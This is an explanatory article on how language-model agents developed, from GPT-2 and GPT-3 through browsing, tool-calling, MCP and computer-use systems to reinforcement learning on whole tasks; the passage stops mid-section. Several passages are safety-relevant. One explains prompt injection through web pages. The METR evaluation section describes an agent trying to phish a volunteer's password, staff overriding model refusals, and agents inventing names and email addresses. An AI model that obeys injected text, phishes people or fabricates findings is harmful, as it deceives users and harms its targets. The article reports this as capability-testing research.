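# Language-model agents on multi-step tasks: how they progressed from text generation to tool use and web browsing, and how fast they may improve

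## Language models, agents and where GPT-2 and GPT-3 started

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network that produces text, to carry out a task over several steps. The program turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a web search or editing a file, and returns the result to the model. The model then chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. People use agents to write software, look things up on the web and prepare documents.

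OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later launched ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both models only produced text, but later agents are built around models of this kind.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

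p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After the words "The next train from Norwich to London leaves at", a good model puts most of the probability on continuations that look like times of day. The correct time depends on the timetable, which the model has no access to.

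The prompt is the text that a user supplies. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both the prompt and the text generated so far. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that the tokens that came next receive higher probability. Nobody has to label the text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of a particular behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts at a task, so it doesn't need example answers. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training shifts the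 model towards the behaviour that received higher rewards.

### GPT-2

Radford, Wu and colleagues described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens. They trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web documents. To get pages of reasonable quality, they used only those that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up.

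OpenAI's researchers suspected that a model would learn tasks from the examples of them in ordinary web pages. For instance, an English writer may quote a French phrase and then translate it, and a model that learns to predict such passages well also learns a little translation. The researchers therefore tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning, by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and kept the first three sentences GPT-2 generated.

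With the cue, GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, and without it they scored 6.4 points lower. Even with the cue the summaries were poor, as three sentences taken at random from the article scored 21.0. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, while systems that could search through documents answered 30 to 50% correctly. Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance on such tasks "far from use-able" for practical purposes.

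GPT-2 was better at continuing a text. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that it gave a reasonable continuation about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The failures included repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water.

### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but made the model more than a hundred times larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a context window of 2,048 tokens, twice that of GPT-2. It was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web text, books and English Wikipedia. Its prose was also better. People who tried to tell its short news articles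 from human ones were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The paper's larger claim was that a user could set the model a task by typing it in a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. None of these changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning typically required thousands of examples and a separate round of training for each new task, so prompting was considerably more convenient.

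Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, which makes the effect of size easy to see. The table shows how accurately four of them answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset without access to documents.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7% | 32.1% |
| 13 billion | 41.8% | 57.5% |
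| 175 billion | 64.3% | 71.2% |

Few-shot accuracy rises tenfold from the smallest model to the largest. Much of that gain must come from stored knowledge, since zero-shot accuracy also rises steeply. Arithmetic is a cleaner test of skill. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions right, and the full GPT-3 got all of them right. Memorisation explains little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. The skill was shallow, though. GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, and its mistakes included not carrying a one.

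"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, leaves open whether the model learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one it saw during pretraining, and suggests that the answer may differ from task to task.

### Why neither model could finish a task with several steps

If asked to find a train time and write it into a document, GPT-3 could produce a sentence stating that it had done so. It would not have searched for the time or changed the document, because nothing connected its output to a browser or a file.

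After the prompt, the only new text the model received was its own output, so an early wrong guess became part of the text it based everything later on. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3's longer passages sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves and began to lose coherence, even though the model didn't have to keep track of anything outside the text.

The models' context windows were also small. Brown and colleagues estimated that a token corresponds to about 0.7 of a word, so GPT-3's window held about 1,400 words and GPT-2's about 700. The instructions, the worked examples and the text of a timetable page would all have had to fit in that window, and a few-shot prompt alone could fill it.

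The last obstacle was the training objective. Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text is likely to continue, and the likely continuation of a request doesn't always fulfil it. On a web page, for example, one exam question usually follows another. A user who typed a plain instruction into GPT-3 might get an answer or more instructions in the same style.

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that a useful system such as a virtual assistant might be better seen as taking "goal-directed actions" than as only making predictions. They suggested learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Researchers later compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long each task takes a person, and placed both GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the range of seconds.

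### Training models to follow instructions

The first remedy followed that suggestion closely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations, which were good responses that the contractors had written. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
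2. The contractors ranked several outputs of the model for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. They applied reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's prediction as the reward.

They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so by this measure the extra training mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

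On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This matters more for agents than the more prominent results do, because an agent that copies a departure time from a web page must also add nothing that isn't in its source, and 21% is still a high error rate.

Human preference is also a limited guide to whether a model can act, because the contractors compared single replies. Almost half of the prompts asked the model to compose text, and most of the others asked for things like answers, ideas, conversation or rewriting. None of the categories that Ouyang and colleagues list covers operating software. InstructGPT still ignored some instructions and could miss a false premise in a question, but it would usually attempt what a plain sentence asked for, and without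 that a user could hardly give it a task.

### Writing out the reasoning

The second change, described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), needed no training. It altered only the examples in a few-shot prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary example gives only the question and the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought example first states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight examples of this kind, a model writes out its own intermediate steps for a new question.

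With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. This was probably a version that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models did not improve, and a GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters dropped from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues found that small models generally wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense.

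They also checked where the gain came from, using LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with chains of thought. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it scored 6.4%, so extra computation alone did not help. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the steps have to come before the answer, where the model can condition on them. Later editions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mention that the phrase "Let's think step by step" gets a large model to do a fair amount of reasoning without any examples.

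Two smaller experiments by Wei and colleagues come close to agents. In one, a program recalculated the sums in the model's written steps, which raised GPT-3's score from 46.9% to 49.6%. In the other, the model had to turn a request into a list of commands for a robot. For example, if a user asked for something to eat that is not a fruit, the model should write commands to find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user and put the bar down. Chains of thought raised PaLM's accuracy on these plans from 80.8% to 91.7%. But PaLM wrote each plan in one go, without feedback from the robot, so it could not have changed the plan if the kitchen had no energy bars.

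### The agent loop

An agent closes this gap by running the model many times and letting the world answer in between. The program that does so is the scaffold. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and carries out its actions. When the model wants something done it writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise. What the scaffold shows it afterwards is the observation, and one action together with its observation makes one step. In outline:

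```
history = [instructions, list of tools, task]
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    output = model(history)
    if output is a final answer: return it and stop
    observation = run_tool(output)
    history = history + [output, observation]
```

The model is the same kind of text predictor as before. It appears only in the third line, and it can use earlier steps only because the last line adds them to its next prompt.

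The scaffold can be very simple, as in an example built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in AI Digest's online explainer *How fast is AI improving?* (2023). GPT-4 is instructed to begin each message with a set phrase and the name of a tool. When it names the command line, the scaffold runs the command that follows and returns the output. With this scaffold, GPT-4 downloaded the code of a rock-paper-scissors game and exploited a flaw that let it win every round. AI Digest noted that it had chosen a successful example and that agents were unreliable at the time. Earlier research systems, including WebGPT in 2021 and ReAct in 2022, ran similar loops.

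Now suppose that a user gives an agent the following brief: "Find the first direct train from Norwich to London after 14:00 on Friday and add it to my notes for the visit." The agent can search the web, open pages, and read and write files. A run might go like this (the times are invented):

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search("Norwich to London trains Friday afternoon")` | Three links, the first to a timetable |
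| 2 | `open(link 1)` | Friday: 14:03, one change; 14:30, direct; 15:00, direct |
| 3 | `append("visit.txt", "Train: 14:30")` | Error: no file "visit.txt". Files here: "london-visit.txt", "budget.txt" |
| 4 | `append("london-visit.txt", "Train: 14:30")` | Saved |
| 5 | `read("london-visit.txt")` | "Meeting at 17:00. Train: 14:30" |

The agent then replies that the 14:30 is in the notes, and because this is a final answer the loop stops.

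The run uses everything that GPT-3 lacked. The agent reads the time from a page, whereas GPT-3 would have had to guess it. At step 2 the agent has to remember the word "direct" and reject the 14:03, which takes instruction following and a little reasoning. At step 3 it guesses the wrong file name, but the error message contains the information it needs to recover. Step 5 is optional, and a careless agent would skip it. All five observations stay in the history, so the prompt grows with each step. Real timetable pages include menus, notices and advertisements, and a single page could overflow a window of 2,048 tokens before the agent had opened any files.

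### Scoring an agent

One successful run doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. To measure that, a researcher could write 100 errands of this type, with different routes, dates and files, and a program that checks after each run whether the right file contains the right time. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. If the agent completes 62 of the 100 errands, its success rate is 62%.

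That figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, using the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n independent tasks. A second agent that scored 68% on another 100 errands of the same type might therefore be no better than the first.

The scoring rule matters as much as the score. Under this rule, an agent that found the right train but saved it in the wrong file gets no credit, the same as an agent that never opened a browser. An agent that deleted the note about the meeting while adding the train would pass, because the program checks only for the time.

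Whether 62% is good depends on how well people do. A human baseline is the score people reach on the same tasks under the same rule, and it is seldom 100%, because people also make mistakes such as misreading a timetable. The GPT-2 paper contains an early, informal baseline. In a footnote, Radford and colleagues report that Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, answered 17 of 100 sampled Natural Questions under the same conditions as the model, then correct the number to 14. GPT-2's 4.1% looks less poor beside that score than beside the 30 to 50% reached by systems that could search documents. A person with a search engine would presumably have scored much higher than 14, so a human baseline means little without a description of who the people were and what they had to work with.

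## How models were connected to tools, search engines and browsers

The train errand in the previous section requires tools for searching, opening pages and writing to a file. Language models gained these tools in stages, mostly between 2021 and 2024. Early systems could usually do one part of such an errand but not the rest.

### WebGPT: a browser made of text

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to the web through a text-only browser in *WebGPT* (2021). At each step the model received a summary containing the question, the part of the current page around the cursor and some other information. It had to answer with one command from a short list.

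| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page behind a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves within the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, normally to write the answer |

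The program ignored anything else the model wrote but counted it towards the limit of 100 actions. The program built a new prompt at every step, which kept the text short enough for GPT-3's small context window but left the model with no memory beyond the summary. After the browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotations and wrote an answer of about a paragraph.

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so it first had to learn them from human examples. Contractors answered about 6,000 questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their commands. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by the models, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model like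 InstructGPT's. Like chess ratings, its scores predict the outcome of a comparison. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which is about 73% for a lead of one point.

The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In 68% of comparisons, people preferred its answers to those of the version trained only to imitate the contractors. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model raised that figure to only 58%, perhaps because making 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites before choosing an answer.

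People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum ELI5 69% of the time. The 56% figure is better evidence because the model and the contractors used the same browser, gave references and worked to similar instructions, whereas many ELI5 questions only ever get a few low-effort answers. Even so, the raters judged an answer largely by its references. Nakano and colleagues warned that this encourages a model to pick references that will convince a rater, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. One false answer said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

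WebGPT could only read web pages and had no command for filling in a form or saving a file. It might have found a 14:30 train, but it could not have saved the time to a user's notes. OpenAI would probably have had to collect more demonstrations to add such commands.

### SayCan: choosing what a robot can do

A language model that directs a robot may suggest a sensible action that the robot can't carry out, such as cleaning up a spilled drink with a vacuum cleaner it doesn't have. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) at Google addressed this problem with SayCan, a system that limited the model to skills the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge".

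The language model, PaLM, doesn't write the plan freely. The program asks how probable PaLM considers each skill's description as the next line of the plan, and multiplies that by the chance that the robot would succeed at the skill right now:

score(skill) = p(skill | instruction, plan so far) × p(success | skill, current state)

A separate network estimates the second factor, the chance that a skill will succeed, from the robot's camera image. Suppose no sponge is in view, and PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The network estimates their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying the two factors gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge. The program adds that skill to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

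On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system planned a correct series of skills 84% of the time and completed the whole instruction 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the change of room affected execution more than planning. Without the second factor, the system planned correctly 67% of the time in the mock kitchen. The robot did worst on instructions with many steps, completing 47% of them. Most of these failures occurred because PaLM ended the plan too early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

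SayCan also had little ability to detect failures. The program added each skill to the plan whether or not it had worked. If the robot dropped a can, PaLM's input would still list the can as picked up, and only the success estimates for the next skills might reflect the failure.

### ReAct: reasoning between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reason and act", returned the result of every action to the model as text. It also let the model write notes to itself, called thoughts. A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no result, but it stays in the prompt, where it can influence the next action. Thoughts are essentially the chain of thought from the previous section, spread out between actions.

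The method needed no further training. PaLM learned the format from one or two worked examples in the prompt when it played a text game or shopped online. The game, ALFWorld, simulates a household. In one run the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop, and the trace went roughly as follows:

| Type | Content |
|---|---|
| Thought | Find a knife, clean it at the sink, then put it on a countertop |
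| Actions | Check the cabinets, the drawers and countertop 1 |
| Observations | No knife in sight; several cabinets and drawers are closed |
| Action | Go to countertop 2 |
| Observation | A knife, a plate, a potato and other things |
| Action | Take the knife |
| Thought | The next thing is to go to the sink and clean it |
| Actions | Go to the sink, clean the knife, return to countertop 1, put it down |

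Without thoughts, the same model found the knife but tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the model kept revisiting the same countertops and repeating the same commands until the run ended.

WebShop, the other test of this kind, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. One task was to buy a 16-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. Without writing out its reasoning, PaLM opened the first search result, a strawberry banana product at $85, and bought it. With ReAct, it first wrote down why two of the results didn't fit, then opened a third and selected the right flavour and pack size. The table gives the share of tasks each method completed.

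| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Actions without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Earlier system trained on demonstrations | 37% | 29.1% |
| Expert human | not given | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld figures for the two prompting methods are each the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across its six, still above the best result without thoughts.

ReAct helped less with questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, answering 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without tools. In a sample that Yao and colleagues checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. ReAct's failures came mostly from faulty reasoning, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, and from searches that returned nothing useful.

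*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later cast doubt on the explanation for ReAct's success. Based on experiments on ALFWorld and similar tasks, it attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. If this is right, ReAct's scores are weak evidence of how a prompted model would do on a task for which nobody has written a similar example. The format has nevertheless lasted, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same cycle of thought, action and observation.

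### Toolformer: a model that makes its own examples

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations, and ReAct needed a suitable example in every prompt. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, looked for a way to avoid both. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and ordinary web text, and had the model produce its own training examples:

1. From a few written examples for each tool, GPT-J inserts possible tool calls into the text. After "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", for instance, it might add a call to a calculator for 400 / 1400.
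2. A program runs each call and records the result, here 0.29.
3. A filter keeps a call only if the result makes the words that follow, here "29%", easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls included.

The filter measures how badly the model predicts the next few tokens, a quantity known as the loss. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the lower of two other losses, one without any call and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call if

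L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Only the first five tokens after the call count, and the nearest count most. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 patients by the 23 in "23%" scored −0.02. The filter isn't perfect, since a pointless search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92.

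Tools made Toolformer much better at arithmetic. On ASDiv, a set of mathematical word problems, it scored 40.4% with tools and 14.8% without them, while GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Search helped less, and Toolformer answered 48.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly under a lenient scoring rule, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3. In a test with smaller models, tools brought little benefit below about 775 million parameters.

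Toolformer could not have completed the train errand. The model had generated each tool call in its training data independently, so it had no examples of using one tool's result as input to another. The researchers also allowed only one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly. Toolformer could send a search query but could not open a result, try different search terms or write down what it had found. The method was also wasteful, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

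### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

ReAct's scaffold had to find the action in whatever text the model wrote, and a small departure from the expected format could break it. In June 2023 OpenAI addressed this in its models, as it announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A developer describes the available functions, including the name and type of each input. OpenAI had fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a request needs one of them and to reply with the inputs in JSON, a standard format for structured data. For the train errand, such a tool call might look like this:

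```
{"name": "find_trains",
 "arguments": {"from": "Norwich", "to": "London",
               "after": "14:00", "direct_only": true}}
```

The developer's program then acts as the scaffold and runs the function. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. This approach makes calls easier for a program to read, but a well-formed call can still contain the wrong station.

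Connecting a model to real services also created a security problem, now known as prompt injection. The result of a tool call enters the same prompt as the user's instructions, so a web page can contain instructions that the model may follow instead of the user's. OpenAI acknowledged a working demonstration of this in the same announcement. It advised developers to ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase, and to use only trusted tools, which isn't possible for an agent that browses the open web.

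Each connection still took separate work. If five applications each need to reach 20 services, developers may have to write 100 connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which reduces this to 25 pieces of software because each application and each service has to support the protocol only once. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* calls the program on the service's side a server and the AI application a client. A server gives the model a list of tools, resources (content that can go into the prompt) and ready-made prompts, as Willison (2024) explained in a blog post with the same title.

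Anthropic gave MCP to an industry group, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later. Both Anthropic and OpenAI back the group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers published its largest revision, which made it stateless. The foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* explains that every request now carries the details needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer without remembering earlier requests. Operators can therefore add machines to a busy service more easily.

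The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. This is good evidence that people now use agents with outside tools at scale, but it doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed, since an agent stuck in a loop also makes many calls.

### Auto-GPT and the tests of 2023

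Anyone who could program could now build an agent with GPT-4 and a few tools. Toran Richards released Auto-GPT, the best known of the early ones, on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. The user typed a broad goal, and GPT-4 broke it into smaller tasks and worked through them in the usual loop, using commands such as searching the web or writing a file. The project attracted a lot of attention, but it often ended up repeating itself or following plans that made no progress toward the goal.

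The best evidence from 2023 on why such agents failed comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. They did not test Auto-GPT, but they cite it as a variant of the same design. All four agents could run commands on a computer, and three could also browse the web and delegate work to other copies of the model. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once.

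| Task | Agents that completed it, out of four |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 |
| Each of the eight remaining tasks | 0 |

In total, the agents completed 9 of 48 runs and earned partial credit on another three. The tasks no agent completed included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

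The agents often made reasonable plans and carried out many individual steps correctly, but they failed when something went wrong. One wrongly blamed an error on invalid credentials, and one invented names and email addresses it couldn't find. More than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. In the longest run that Kinniment and colleagues describe, which took more than a hundred actions, an agent had to obtain a volunteer's Harvard password with a fake email. Near the beginning, it researched a different person with the same name. It then built an unconvincing login page and finally got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

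METR's staff overrode refusals and repaired some faults in the browsing tool, so the agents had slightly more help than an ordinary user would have given them. But the researchers always had the models choose the most probable next token, which makes runs easier to reproduce but may make agents repeat themselves. Yao and colleagues had suspected that this setting caused ReAct's repetitions. Kinniment and colleagues also thought that better scaffolds or fine-tuning could produce much more capable agents. Their results are therefore better evidence of how GPT-4 performed in a simple loop than of what it could do. They do show that tools alone were not enough, since the agents failed many tasks for which they had the right tools.

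### Three ways to show an agent a web page

Browsing was a weak point in several of those runs, partly because a web page exists in more than one form. The page's source code is HTML. From it the browser builds an accessibility tree, a list of headings, links, buttons and other elements that allows screen readers to describe the page to blind people. The browser also draws the page on the screen, and a program can capture that as a screenshot. A button for booking the 14:30 train might reach the model in any of these forms:

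| What the model receives | Example | Matching action |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | `<button id="b41" class="btn-sm">Book</button>` | Click the element with the id `b41` |
| Accessibility tree | `[41] button "Book 14:30, direct"` | `click(41)` |
| Screenshot | An image with a small blue button | `click(812, 436)` |

HTML is the most complete representation of a page, and a program can find an exact element in it. But the source of a modern page includes scripts, styling and hidden elements, and it can fill a large part of the context window. It also gives a poor idea of how the page looks. The fake Harvard page in METR's test was so unconvincing partly because the agent worked from its own summary of the real page's HTML.

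The accessibility tree is usually much shorter, and its numbered elements leave little doubt about where a click will land. But its quality depends on the website's developer. If an icon has no label, the tree may list it only as "button", and a map or chart drawn as an image may hardly appear.

A screenshot shows the model what a person would see, and it works with any program that has a window, including old office software that the model can't connect to in any other way. However, the model must understand images and click precisely, because a click a few pixels off may open the wrong menu. It also sees only the visible part of a page, so a long document takes many rounds of scrolling. Many agents combine screenshots with other forms of input, for instance by drawing numbered boxes around the buttons so that the model can give a button's number instead of its position.

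### The first general computer-use products

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use for developers, along with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer provides the computer, usually a virtual machine isolated from anything important. Claude sees the screen through screenshots, and its actions include moving the pointer to a position, clicking and typing. It can miss a message that appears only briefly between two screenshots. At first, it also had trouble scrolling and dragging.

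OpenAI's Operator, aimed at consumers, followed in January 2025 as a preview for US subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, so it could order groceries but could not edit a file on the user's desktop. Its model combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning on using graphical interfaces. Operator asked the user to take over for passwords and payment details, and to confirm important steps such as placing an order. These pauses reduced the risk of expensive mistakes and of prompt injection, but required the user to stay nearby.

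Neither system needed a custom connector for each website, which was the main advance over function calling. Both were slower, because every click required another screenshot and another run of a large model, and both did considerably worse than people on benchmarks at launch. In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could read pages as text and run commands as well as look at the screen.

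### How 2026 scaffolds handle long tasks

A long task produces more text than fits comfortably in the context window. If each observation takes 1,500 tokens, 200 steps produce 300,000 tokens from observations alone. METR's simple 2023 scaffold dropped the oldest actions when the context window filled up, so an agent could lose the record of something it had already tried.

Scaffolds in 2026 usually have the model write a summary before the context window fills up. The summary records the goal, what the agent has done and what remains, and it replaces most of the old text. WebGPT did something similar at every step, but a program wrote its summaries to a fixed pattern. A model can decide what is important, but it can get this wrong. If the summary of the train errand leaves out the word "direct", the agent may later book the 14:03, which involves a change, and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

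Files offer some protection against this, because the agent can write its plan, its findings and the user's exact instructions to a file and reread them when needed. METR's 2023 prompt included a suggestion to leave written instructions for later copies of the model, and its scaffold saved long outputs to files instead of putting them in the prompt. The idea has therefore changed less than models' ability to use it. But notes can go out of date, and an agent that relies on an old one may repeat or undo work.

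For larger jobs, the main agent can pass parts of the work to subagents. Each subagent is another run of the model with its own empty context window and a short brief, and it returns only its conclusions. Ten subagents can read ten long reports at the same time without filling the main agent's window. But a subagent knows only what the brief says about the task. METR's agents often left out essential details such as account credentials when they delegated, apparently without realizing that the other copy couldn't see them. Subagents also use more computing power in total, and two of them may do the same work or reach conclusions that conflict.

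Many agents now also write code for tasks that earlier agents did by clicking. To copy the totals from 200 invoices into a spreadsheet, an agent working through the screen might open each file, find the number and type it into a cell, which takes at least 600 actions. An agent with access to the files can write a short program that does all of this in one step. The invoices don't have to enter the prompt, and the agent can correct the program and run it again. A program can also call several MCP tools in a row and return only the final result.

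Code needs a way to reach the data, such as a file or a service that accepts requests from programs. Many websites offer only pages meant for people, so the agent still has to click through them. A program also repeats its mistakes. If it reads the subtotal instead of the total, all 200 rows will be wrong, so the agent has to check at least a few against the original invoices.

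## How models are trained to act over many steps

The agents METR tested in 2023 often failed when something went wrong. Better scaffolds help only up to a point, because the model itself has to notice an error and choose a different action. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks, so the models learn from the results of their own actions.

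### Why imitation leaves an agent weak at recovery

WebGPT learned to browse by imitating contractors, and the same method works for other tools. Researchers collect demonstrations and fine-tune the model to minimise a loss, which *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives in essentially this form:

L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a situation from a demonstration, aᵢ is the expert's action in that situation, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that action. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the expert's actions.

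All these situations come from the expert's runs. In the train errand, an expert would probably open "london-visit.txt" straight away, so the demonstration wouldn't include the error message that the agent saw after guessing the wrong file name. An agent trained only on such runs will eventually make a small mistake, which puts it in a situation unlike its training data, where another mistake is more likely. The agent has also never seen what happens after any action other than the expert's.

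Material from the web has a similar gap. In its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, found that much of the public data on operating software lists actions without the reasoning behind them. Models trained only on such data copy the actions without the logic, according to the report. To train its computer-use agent, UI-TARS-2, the company therefore had people say their thoughts aloud while they completed tasks. These demonstrations still didn't include the agent's own mistakes, so ByteDance also had people correct the agent while it worked. An annotator accepted or replaced each action the agent proposed, so the corrections applied to situations the agent had reached by itself.

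*PivotOPD* (2026) trained a model to recover from mistakes. In one run of ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, the model picked up a tomato when it needed an egg. The untrained model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg. After training, the model set the tomato aside, took the egg and finished the task. Across 72 mistakes of this kind, the trained model recovered roughly nine times as often as the untrained one.

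### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

One round of reinforcement learning on a whole task goes like this:

1. A program sets up an environment, such as a virtual computer with a browser and some text files, and gives the model a task.
2. The model attempts the task in the usual agent loop until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.
3. An automatic check inspects the result. For the train errand, it could open "london-visit.txt" and look for "14:30".
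4. The check assigns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. An algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the actions in successful attempts more probable. The program then resets the environment for the next attempt.

The update usually follows what researchers call the policy gradient:

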